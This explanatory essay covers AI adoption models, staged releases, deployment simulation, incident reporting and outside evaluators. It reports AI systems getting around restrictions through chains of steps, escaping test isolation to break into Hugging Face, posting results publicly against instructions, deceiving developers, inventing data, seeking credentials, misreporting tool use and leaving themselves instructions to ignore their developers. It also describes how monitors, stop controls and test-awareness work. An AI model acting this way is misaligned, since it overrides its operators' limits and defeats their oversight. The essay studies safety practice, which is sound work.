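Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology. Let D be the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N, and η the chance that the sector cannot go back. With a discount rate of r and growth rates g_O and g_N, the sector should adopt when

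N − O > pλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, pλη is the yearly chance of being trapped by a disaster, and the bracketed term is the value of what the sector would then lose.

In the example, half of the adopting sectors cannot go back, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology's productivity grows by 2% a year. If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, it is about 13% more productive than the old one after 20 years. In a sector where the damage would be twice its output, and where the old technology produces 1 unit a year, switching then gains 0.13 but brings an expected loss of 0.27, so the sector should wait. After 30 years the gain is 0.20 and the expected loss is 0.18, so it should switch.

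Sectors that could do less damage adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous adopt it last. Adoption eventually speeds up as people grow confident that no disaster is coming. Every sector has adopted the technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, but only after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because of the last term of the formula. A loss that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth 71 units today, but one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500. Delay also matters less when the technology grows faster, because more of its benefit lies in the future.

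In this model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. In one version, a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output counts only half of that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology, or reduce the problem by barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk had fallen.

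The delays are long partly because the two technologies in the example are equally productive in the first year, so a sector that waits gives up nothing at first. If AI were already much better than the old way of working, sectors would have a stronger reason to start early.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover AI is harmful only by using it. In his two-period model, the more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out before the second. If AI is harmful and half the economy adopts it, they have a 50% chance of finding out. If the whole economy adopts it, they learn for certain whether it is harmful. He calls the alternative, in which tests find the harm without any adoption, "lab learning".

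Suppose AI brings $20 billion of benefits per period if everyone uses it, but has a 30% chance of also doing $70 billion of damage. Using it loses an average of $1 billion per period, so a government with no chance to learn would reject it. Ignoring discounting, the best choices in Gans's model and their average gains over both periods are as follows.

| How people learn | They can stop using AI | They cannot stop using AI |
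|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Adopt fully at once: $13 billion | Adopt in about half the economy: $2.3 billion |
| From tests that find the harm half the time | Wait one period: $6.5 billion | Wait one period: $6.5 billion |

In the first case, the government expects to lose $1 billion in the first period. It then knows whether AI is harmful, and 70% of the time it can go on to gain $20 billion in benefits. In the second case, the government has to limit its use of AI in the first period because it cannot undo that use. If it can test AI, it has no reason to use AI just to learn whether it is harmful.

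The effect of irreversibility on adoption also depends on the initial odds. Here AI looks like a bad bet at the start, so the chance to learn from use speeds up adoption even if nobody can reverse it. A government that considered AI a good bet from the start would adopt it even without the chance to learn, and irreversibility would be a reason to slow down.

Which model fits better depends on the harm. Gans points out that tests work best when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as they often do for medicines and buildings. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial may show that students cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools will have changed after ten years of chatbot use. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they acknowledge that people might learn something from early use in a few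 sectors.

Neither model includes the relevant kind of coupling. Gans assumes that doubling adoption doubles the chance of discovering a harm. That is roughly right for rare faults that users report, but a second million people using the same model add little to what is known about its training method. If use in 5% of the economy already gave a 50% chance of finding the harm, the average gain in the irreversible case would be $6.1 billion instead of $2.3 billion, nearly as good as with tests. In his June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

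He also recommends developing different designs, even if one of them dominates the market. Otherwise, by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that regulators have nothing to replace it with. He cites nuclear power, where military needs favoured reactor designs that were not necessarily the safest or most efficient.

In both models, society survives the disaster and can decide what to do next. If the first sign of harm also ends everyone's ability to respond, there is no second period in which to use the lesson, and the case for adopting quickly in order to learn disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their way of weighing damage against output may also be unsuited to existential risk.

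### Harm from a single site

Staggered adoption and varied designs protect regions from one another's failures only if those failures stay local. Even without coupling, a single deployment of a sufficiently capable system might harm everyone. Pinker quotes a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and infects almost everyone before anyone notices. Using a different model in local hospitals would not protect people from such an attack.

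If a fatal flaw in any one region's system would destroy all 20 regions in the earlier example, the chance of disaster is 2% with one shared design and 33% with 20 independent designs, because any of the 20 could fail. Variety therefore makes losing everything about 17 times as likely, although it made that almost impossible when failures stayed local.

This gets worse over time if the ability to build such systems spreads. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The leading developer's caution would not protect anyone from the other five. If each of the six had an independent 2% chance of destroying the world, the chance that at least one would do so is about 11%.

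Christiano partly agrees. He writes that if an incredibly powerful misaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. But he thinks one system is very unlikely to become so much stronger than everything else. By the time an AI could easily overpower humanity with advanced technology, other AI systems would probably have transformed research, or would already have killed people in "more boring ways". Whether a misaligned AI at one site could cause an irreversible failure therefore depends on what the rest of the world can do as well as on the system itself.

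In 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI got onto the internet and later hacked other companies, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This showed that a fault at one site can reach outsiders, but people could still investigate and respond afterwards, so it was a warning rather than an irrecoverable failure.

Other AI systems could help defend against a dangerous one by repairing weak software, watching for attacks or designing vaccines. Having a variety of systems would help, provided the defenders did not share the attacker's faults. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that having superintelligences police one another would be one more scheme that had to work the first time. People could rehearse it with weaker systems, but not under the conditions that matter. The objection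 is weaker if the defences improve alongside the systems they have to stop, since people could then test them against many smaller attacks. It is strongest if one system pulls far ahead, because no earlier attack would have been a fair test.

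## Limited trials before wide release

A failure usually does less harm if few people are using the system. A contained trial is a test or limited release in which a failure can do little harm and people can stop it. In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group first and widens access only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, and CrowdStrike adopted the practice for its small files after the 2024 outage.

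A careful developer might put a new model through five stages. Suppose the model is for an assistant that does bookkeeping for small shops.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated use | The model answers last month's questions, and nobody acts on the answers | Faults that are common in ordinary questions | How people respond to the answers |
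| Internal use | The developer's staff use it for their own accounts | Faults in long tasks with real tools | Problems of customers unlike the staff |
| Trusted outside users | Twenty accountants and a few safety researchers look for mistakes | Faults that only a specialist would recognise | Careless everyday use |
| Small public share | One shop in a hundred gets it | Faults in everyday use | Rare faults, and those that need many users |
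| Full release | Every shop gets it | Rare faults and effects on whole markets | Slow harms, if nobody is left for comparison |

More people use the model at each stage, but the possible harm does not always rise with their number. One employee's agent with access to the company's source code could do more damage than a million people asking for recipes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model in internal use can reach the internet, the staff's messages and the source code. OpenAI considers the move from isolated research to internal use a large change in risk.

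### Replaying old conversations

The simplest way to simulate use is to reuse real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a recent conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then count the faults in these replies. If the company releases the new model, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check their forecast.

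OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of fault, including forbidden content and lies about the use of tools. The median forecast of how often a fault would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about seven or 15.

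The method was best at predicting large changes. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times as common, or as rare, from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted seven. But the researchers' forecasts for all 20 faults in GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model.

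The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later established that the same method would have discovered it before that model's release.

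A replay also ends after one reply. If the bookkeeping assistant gives a shopkeeper a wrong tax rate, the replay won't include the shopkeeper's next question, which might have exposed the mistake or made it worse. And the replayed questions come from people who were using the old model. Once they learn that the new one can file a tax return by itself, they will ask it to, and the old conversations won't include that request.

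### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Internal use can reveal what a model does when it works alone for hours or days with real tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial. The company had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored what the model did.

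The model soon behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it gained access it was not supposed to have through a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone. OpenAI's safeguards had mostly checked single actions, so they were poorly suited to detecting where such a series was leading.

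OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents, with tasks as long as those in real use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because the model had tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it. The user can then look at what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.
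- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

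Trial and error worked here much as its supporters hope. The failures happened before any customer had the model, and the company could trace them and use them to improve its tests. The company also reports that models which did better on the new tests behaved better in real use, so the tests measured more than those particular incidents.

The replays are weaker evidence, since a model does not do the same thing every time and the researchers could not rebuild each situation exactly. Suppose an unrepaired model misbehaves in 30% of replays of a situation. It would have a 17% chance of behaving well in all of five replays, and the developer might then conclude that a repair had worked when it had done nothing. With 20 replays, the chance would be less than 0.1%. The replays also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so they could not show whether the monitor would recognise a new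 kind of misbehaviour.

The trial was not fully contained either. During an internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only inside the company, while the contest's rules called for participants to post theirs publicly. After about an hour, the model found a way past the restrictions on its access and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other teams had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. So did Anthropic's Opus 4.7, a model that the firm Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest.

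The leaked method was useful, and nobody seems to have been harmed. But the posting linked two trials that should have been separate. Part of Opus 4.7's result came from OpenAI's model, so the two models' results were not independent. OpenAI could withdraw the posting, but others would still know what they had learned from it.

### Trusted outsiders and restricted access

A company's staff may share its assumptions about how people will use a model, and they may want the release to go ahead. Outsiders can bring different tests and have less at stake in the release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work on site, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

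Being on site matters because outsiders usually lack records of what users really ask, which are the most realistic material. Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast faults in the same OpenAI models. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. When they used the public conversations to predict which of two models would have less of a given fault, they were right 64% of the time. An outsider with public data can therefore get a rough idea of a model's faults, but would often rank two similar models wrongly.

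Developers also limit access after release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Mythos lacks those safeguards, and organisations in these fields have to apply for it. OpenAI similarly reserves some abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences for specialists it has vetted.

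Restricted access of this kind mainly reduces misuse by people. It does less to contain a fault in the model, because everyone who uses Fable already has the same underlying model. If that model tended to invent laboratory results, it could do so in a pupil's homework as well as in a hospital's research. The specialists might recognise the fault first, which would help everybody. But Fable's safeguards could block the requests that trigger a fault specialists see in Mythos, and any fault in those safeguards will never appear in Mythos.

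### Deciding not to release

A trial protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The quotation in the title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, refers to the model's safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

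Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Canceling it must have been costly, though less so than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month and customers still had a recent model to use. A company with nothing else to sell would find it harder to cancel a release.

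The case is good evidence that alignment tests can prevent a release. It also suggests that the lessons from the long-running model did not fully carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra, which also exceeded its task, though the tests built from the earlier incidents may have helped to catch it. We can't tell from one cancellation how many faulty models would pass. The tests found deception that the model displayed while being tested, and a model that hid it better might have gone on sale.

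No one can check how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if released. A developer that shelves a model never learns whether its tests were too strict, just as a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The developer can learn a little more by keeping the model in a contained trial and studying the causes of the deception there, without putting customers at risk.

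### How many uses reveal a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs in each use with probability p. The probability that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the probability of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and a trial of 3 million has a 95% chance. In general, a developer needs about 3/p uses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p per use.

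A model that passes such a trial can still fail many times after full release. If 500 million people each use the model once a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen 500 times a day. A 1% release has 5 million uses a day, enough to reveal this failure within about 14 hours. A failure that occurs once in 100 million uses would take 300 million uses to reveal, or 60 days at 1%. After a full release it would happen about five times a day, so the developer would probably learn of it at once, but from people it had already harmed.

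The formula assumes that somebody recognises the failure. If reviewers recognise only one case in ten, the chance of finding the one-in-a-million failure in 3 million uses falls from 95% to 26%. Reviewers may also need more than one case to see a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind of fault only if it appeared at least ten times. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new faults, so each fault had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average. With about 700,000 replies, they could therefore expect to catch faults that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. OpenAI warns that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

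The formula also assumes that the uses are independent and equally risky. Suppose instead that the failure affects only one user in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual way of recording sales, and that it occurs in 1% of that user's requests. The overall rate is still one in a million, but the chance of seeing the failure in a trial of 3 million uses now depends on how many people take part. If 1,000 people make 3,000 requests each, the chance is only 9.5%, because the group probably includes no affected users. If 30,000 people make 100 requests each, the chance is 85%. A developer looking for unknown faults should therefore add new users before asking existing ones to do more.

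Testers can find a rare failure much faster if they know where to look. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million conversations, and only when someone asks about medicines for a newborn, which happens in one conversation in 1,000. The mistake then occurs in one in 1,000 of those conversations, so testing 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding it. Williams and colleagues suggest including extra conversations of the riskier kinds and then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for them, though testers can do this only for dangers they have thought of.

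However many uses of one model a developer samples, it still has only one trial of its training method.

### Failures that need a crowd

Some failures do not occur in a small trial. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the same quiet beach to everyone, and the beach has 300 parking spaces. In a 1% trial, 40 cars arrive and all of them can park. After the full release, 4,000 arrive and most cannot. The formula doesn't apply here because the probability of failure depends on how many people use the assistant.

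Other failures happen only when two users of the new version interact. Suppose companies use a model to negotiate deliveries, and when both sides use the new version, one negotiation in 1,000 ends in an agreement that neither company wanted. With a million negotiations a day, a full release produces 1,000 such agreements daily. If a random 1% of companies have the new version, both sides use it in only one negotiation in 10,000, or 100 a day. A trial with a hundredth of the companies therefore produces a bad agreement only about once in ten days, a ten-thousandth of the rate under full release.

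A developer can give the new version to companies that mostly trade with one another, so that copies of it interact more often. The developer then learns more from the trial, but one local economy bears all of the risk. Researchers can also simulate a crowd, as they have done with markets of AI traders, but they have to guess how the people in it would react.

### Keeping some users on an older version

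A developer that releases a new version to most people can still keep a small random group on the old one for comparison. Comparing the same people before and after the update is less reliable, because much else can change in the meantime. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions caused some of this variation, but a developer that compared only the averages before and after an update could still easily misjudge what caused a change.

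The old version also provides a fallback. If the new one fails, engineers know that the old one still works with today's software, because some people are still using it. They also need enough computers to run it for everyone, since the computers that serve 1% of users cannot also serve the other 99%.

People in the comparison group have to wait for improvements. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice about medicines to five users in a million each day, and the new one to two in a million. If a developer with 500 million users keeps 5% of them on the old version, 75 more people a day receive dangerous advice than if everyone had switched. If it keeps 1%, 15 more people do. The 1% group is still large enough to show the difference almost at once, because it would have about 25 cases on the first day, compared with ten if the old version were as good as the new one. The developer could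 then move these people to the new version.

Slow harms are harder to study with limited trials. To learn whether a tutoring model leaves pupils less able to work alone after three years, a developer would have to keep some pupils on the old version for three years while everyone else received every improvement. If the developer can separate fixes for known dangers from the other changes, it could reduce the disadvantage to those pupils by making the fixes in both versions, and still measure the effect of the other changes.

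Customers who choose to stay on an old version are a poor substitute for a random group. They may be more cautious than others, or have more complicated software, and either could explain a difference in results. The old and new versions are also usually closely related, so comparing them can reveal what the update changed but not the faults they share.

### Safe trials and realistic trials

Safer trials usually resemble real use less. If an assistant can only pretend to pay invoices, its developer can't be sure what it would do with a real bank account, though it can't empty one during the trial. Williams and colleagues write that to forecast the behaviour of an agent that uses tools accurately, they would have to let it act on real systems, where it could leak information or damage files during the test itself.

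They solved this by having another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the program code, records of past responses and read-only access to some live services. They then had a judge based on GPT-5.4 try to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The simulated sessions fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without any of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. The result is impressive, but GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a model may miss the same kinds of flaws that it produces.

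OpenAI notes that some alignment tests have already given distorted results because models recognised them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a session was real or a test, it recognised traditional tests at least 98.9% of the time. It called only 5.1% of replayed conversations tests, close to the 5.4% rate for real conversations. Replaying ordinary conversations therefore avoids much of the problem. Replays are less useful for studying extreme situations, which seldom come up in ordinary conversations, and a test of whether a model would commit a serious crime is hard to make look ordinary.

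A simulation can also be unsafe, because the test environment may fail to contain the models being tested. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many incidents of this sort. OpenAI accepts that its controls were insufficient but adds that its models improved faster than it had expected. Both explanations fit the public posting by the long-running model, because the restrictions had a gap that earlier models had not been persistent enough to find. Developers therefore cannot assume that an environment that contained one model will also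 contain its successor.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has other models try to break out of the training environment, 日本時事新聞 reports. It has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company has had as many as 10,000 agents work on one mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they could still take up to 35,000 more actions before they stopped.

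People may also take much longer to stop a problem than software takes to detect it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a limited connection to the outside. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Because a model can already do harm during training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it, well before anyone considers a release.

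More testing does not make up for a lack of realism. Suppose a failure that occurs once in a million tasks in a real office is only one-fiftieth as frequent in a mock one. The chance that 3 million simulated tasks reveal it is then about 6% instead of 95%. If the failure occurs only in a real office, no number of simulated tasks will reveal it. Simulation is still worth doing first, because it can find faults before they harm customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring in use, simulations and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

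Developers can sometimes keep the conditions real but limit the consequences. An assistant could pay real invoices of up to $50, and larger ones once it had proved reliable. This works if its behaviour does not depend on the amount. A model that would cheat only for a large gain would handle the small payments honestly, so the first large payment would be the first real test. The developer could instead let the assistant order payments of any size but have the bank hold each one for a day, so that a person could cancel it. This is more realistic but slows payments. A hold would not help with actions that take effect at once, such as publishing a file that others can copy before anyone removes it.

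## Reporting failures and allowing time to correct them

A developer that finds a fault in a contained trial can repair its own model. Other developers may be about to make the same mistake, and they can avoid it only if they hear about the fault in time. Somebody has to notice the failure, report it, investigate the cause and publish the findings, and other organisations then have to change what they do, a process aviation has followed for half a century.

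### How pilots report their mistakes

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

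The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to handle the reports. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the names and return the slip that identifies the sender. They alert the FAA and the airlines to urgent hazards, and publish many of the reports in an open database.

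The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless they concern a crime or an accident. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. Reporting a mistake therefore lowers a pilot's risk of punishment. People send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

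AI differs from aviation in ways that make reporting harder. A misleading chart misleads every airline that uses it, but a fault in one company's model may not exist in another's. Pilots also have a personal interest in learning about hazards, because they are on the plane. And AI has no equivalent of NASA, a trusted recipient that neither competes with the companies nor punishes their staff.

### OpenAI's six incidents

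On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and announced a procedure for disclosing others. According to Fried and Sabin, the company's models had hidden mistakes, invented missing data, looked for login credentials without permission, put files on public websites and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. An unreleased model had also left itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages.

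Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually complex cases that involve other companies, take longer. OpenAI may issue a notice before it has finished investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

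The arrangement is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, how much to investigate and what to publish. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. Still, OpenAI went further than United did in 1974, because competitors can read about its failures.

The targets also leave out the time before anybody flags a case. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

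OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives employees some protection by forbidding retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and allowing anonymous reports. But the company making this promise also decides whom to dismiss. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. NPR does not link the dismissals to any incident report, but colleagues may become more cautious whatever the reason was.

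### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make some reporting compulsory.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom and by when | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing automatically | In force since August 2025 |
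| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report broadly similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | An annual report by that office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

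The EU's AI Act requires developers only to report incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines, counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the other two deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

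The Act would also require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

These laws mostly cover failures that have already done serious harm. Under SB 53, three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed would probably not qualify. According to The Next Web, an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents filled a disused wiki with posts also did not clearly fit any category in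 the EU code, which OpenAI had signed.

Failures that do little harm are the most useful to learn from, because people can act on them before anyone suffers. United's near miss hurt nobody, so a law that required reporting only deaths would not have covered it.

Another weakness is that other developers may never see the reports. An official who receives two similar reports might warn the rest of the industry, but a competitor cannot learn much from an anonymised total. Still, companies may report more frankly in private, and a detailed public account could help attackers. NASA's practice suggests a compromise in which the account of what went wrong is published without the names.

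The American rules could also change if a federal law overrode the states and removed the duties in California and New York. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### What the number of reports can hide

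Suppose a developer's models misbehave seriously 100 times in a year. The company notices 30% of these cases and publishes half of those, so the public reads about 15. The next year it improves both its models and its monitoring. There are only 80 cases, but it notices 60% of them and again publishes half, so the public reads about 24. The company looks worse although its models have improved. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models will have no cases to report and may look safest.

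NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports does not show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. To estimate that frequency, investigators need a sample that does not depend on anyone's choice to report, such as a random selection from all the tasks a model performed.

Companies can also choose which failures to publish. A company might disclose failures it has already repaired and hold back those it cannot explain, though others could learn more from the unexplained ones. OpenAI says its framework favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, but outsiders have no list of the cases it decided not to publish. Publishing the number of cases flagged, closed and withheld would help, even without the details.

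When many people use the same model, a single fault can produce many reports. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a single entry in a database of AI incidents, covers reports from several developers whose files the model had deleted without permission. Grouping the reports avoids counting one fault many times, but the separate reports still matter for judging how much damage the fault did and finding what triggers it.

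For example, suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of a model deleting files and one report each of five other faults. Those 55 reports cover only six faults, and if three of the single reports stem from the same way of rewarding models in training, the six faults have only four causes. A regulator that went by the number of reports would spend nearly all its time on the file deletions. If it recorded the model version and the cause, it could see which developers needed to change their methods. OpenAI's six incidents may also provide fewer than six lessons, since they all come from one company and two of them involved models uploading files to public hosting services.

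### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can check a company's account of a failure only if they can see what happened. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training, monitoring and internal use.

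Outsiders once faced stricter terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators study the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

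A developer can still redact the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material and describe much of what was missing. Readers therefore know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it. A second opinion would be especially useful here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

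Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An assessor therefore cannot check a company against an accepted standard. Researchers would have to develop the standard first, and to do that they need evidence they can all examine and dispute.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests, starting in early December, and calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. An unredacted version of the report goes to a safety committee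 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI. The project's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026), do not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But if an engineer mentioned to an assessor that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said.

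In NPR's article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said informal conversations with employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing." Von Arx objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

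METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff may recognise a failure at one company because they have seen it at the other, as far as confidentiality allows. But if METR's methods miss a fault, both companies may miss it too, so the industry also needs assessors who use different methods.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

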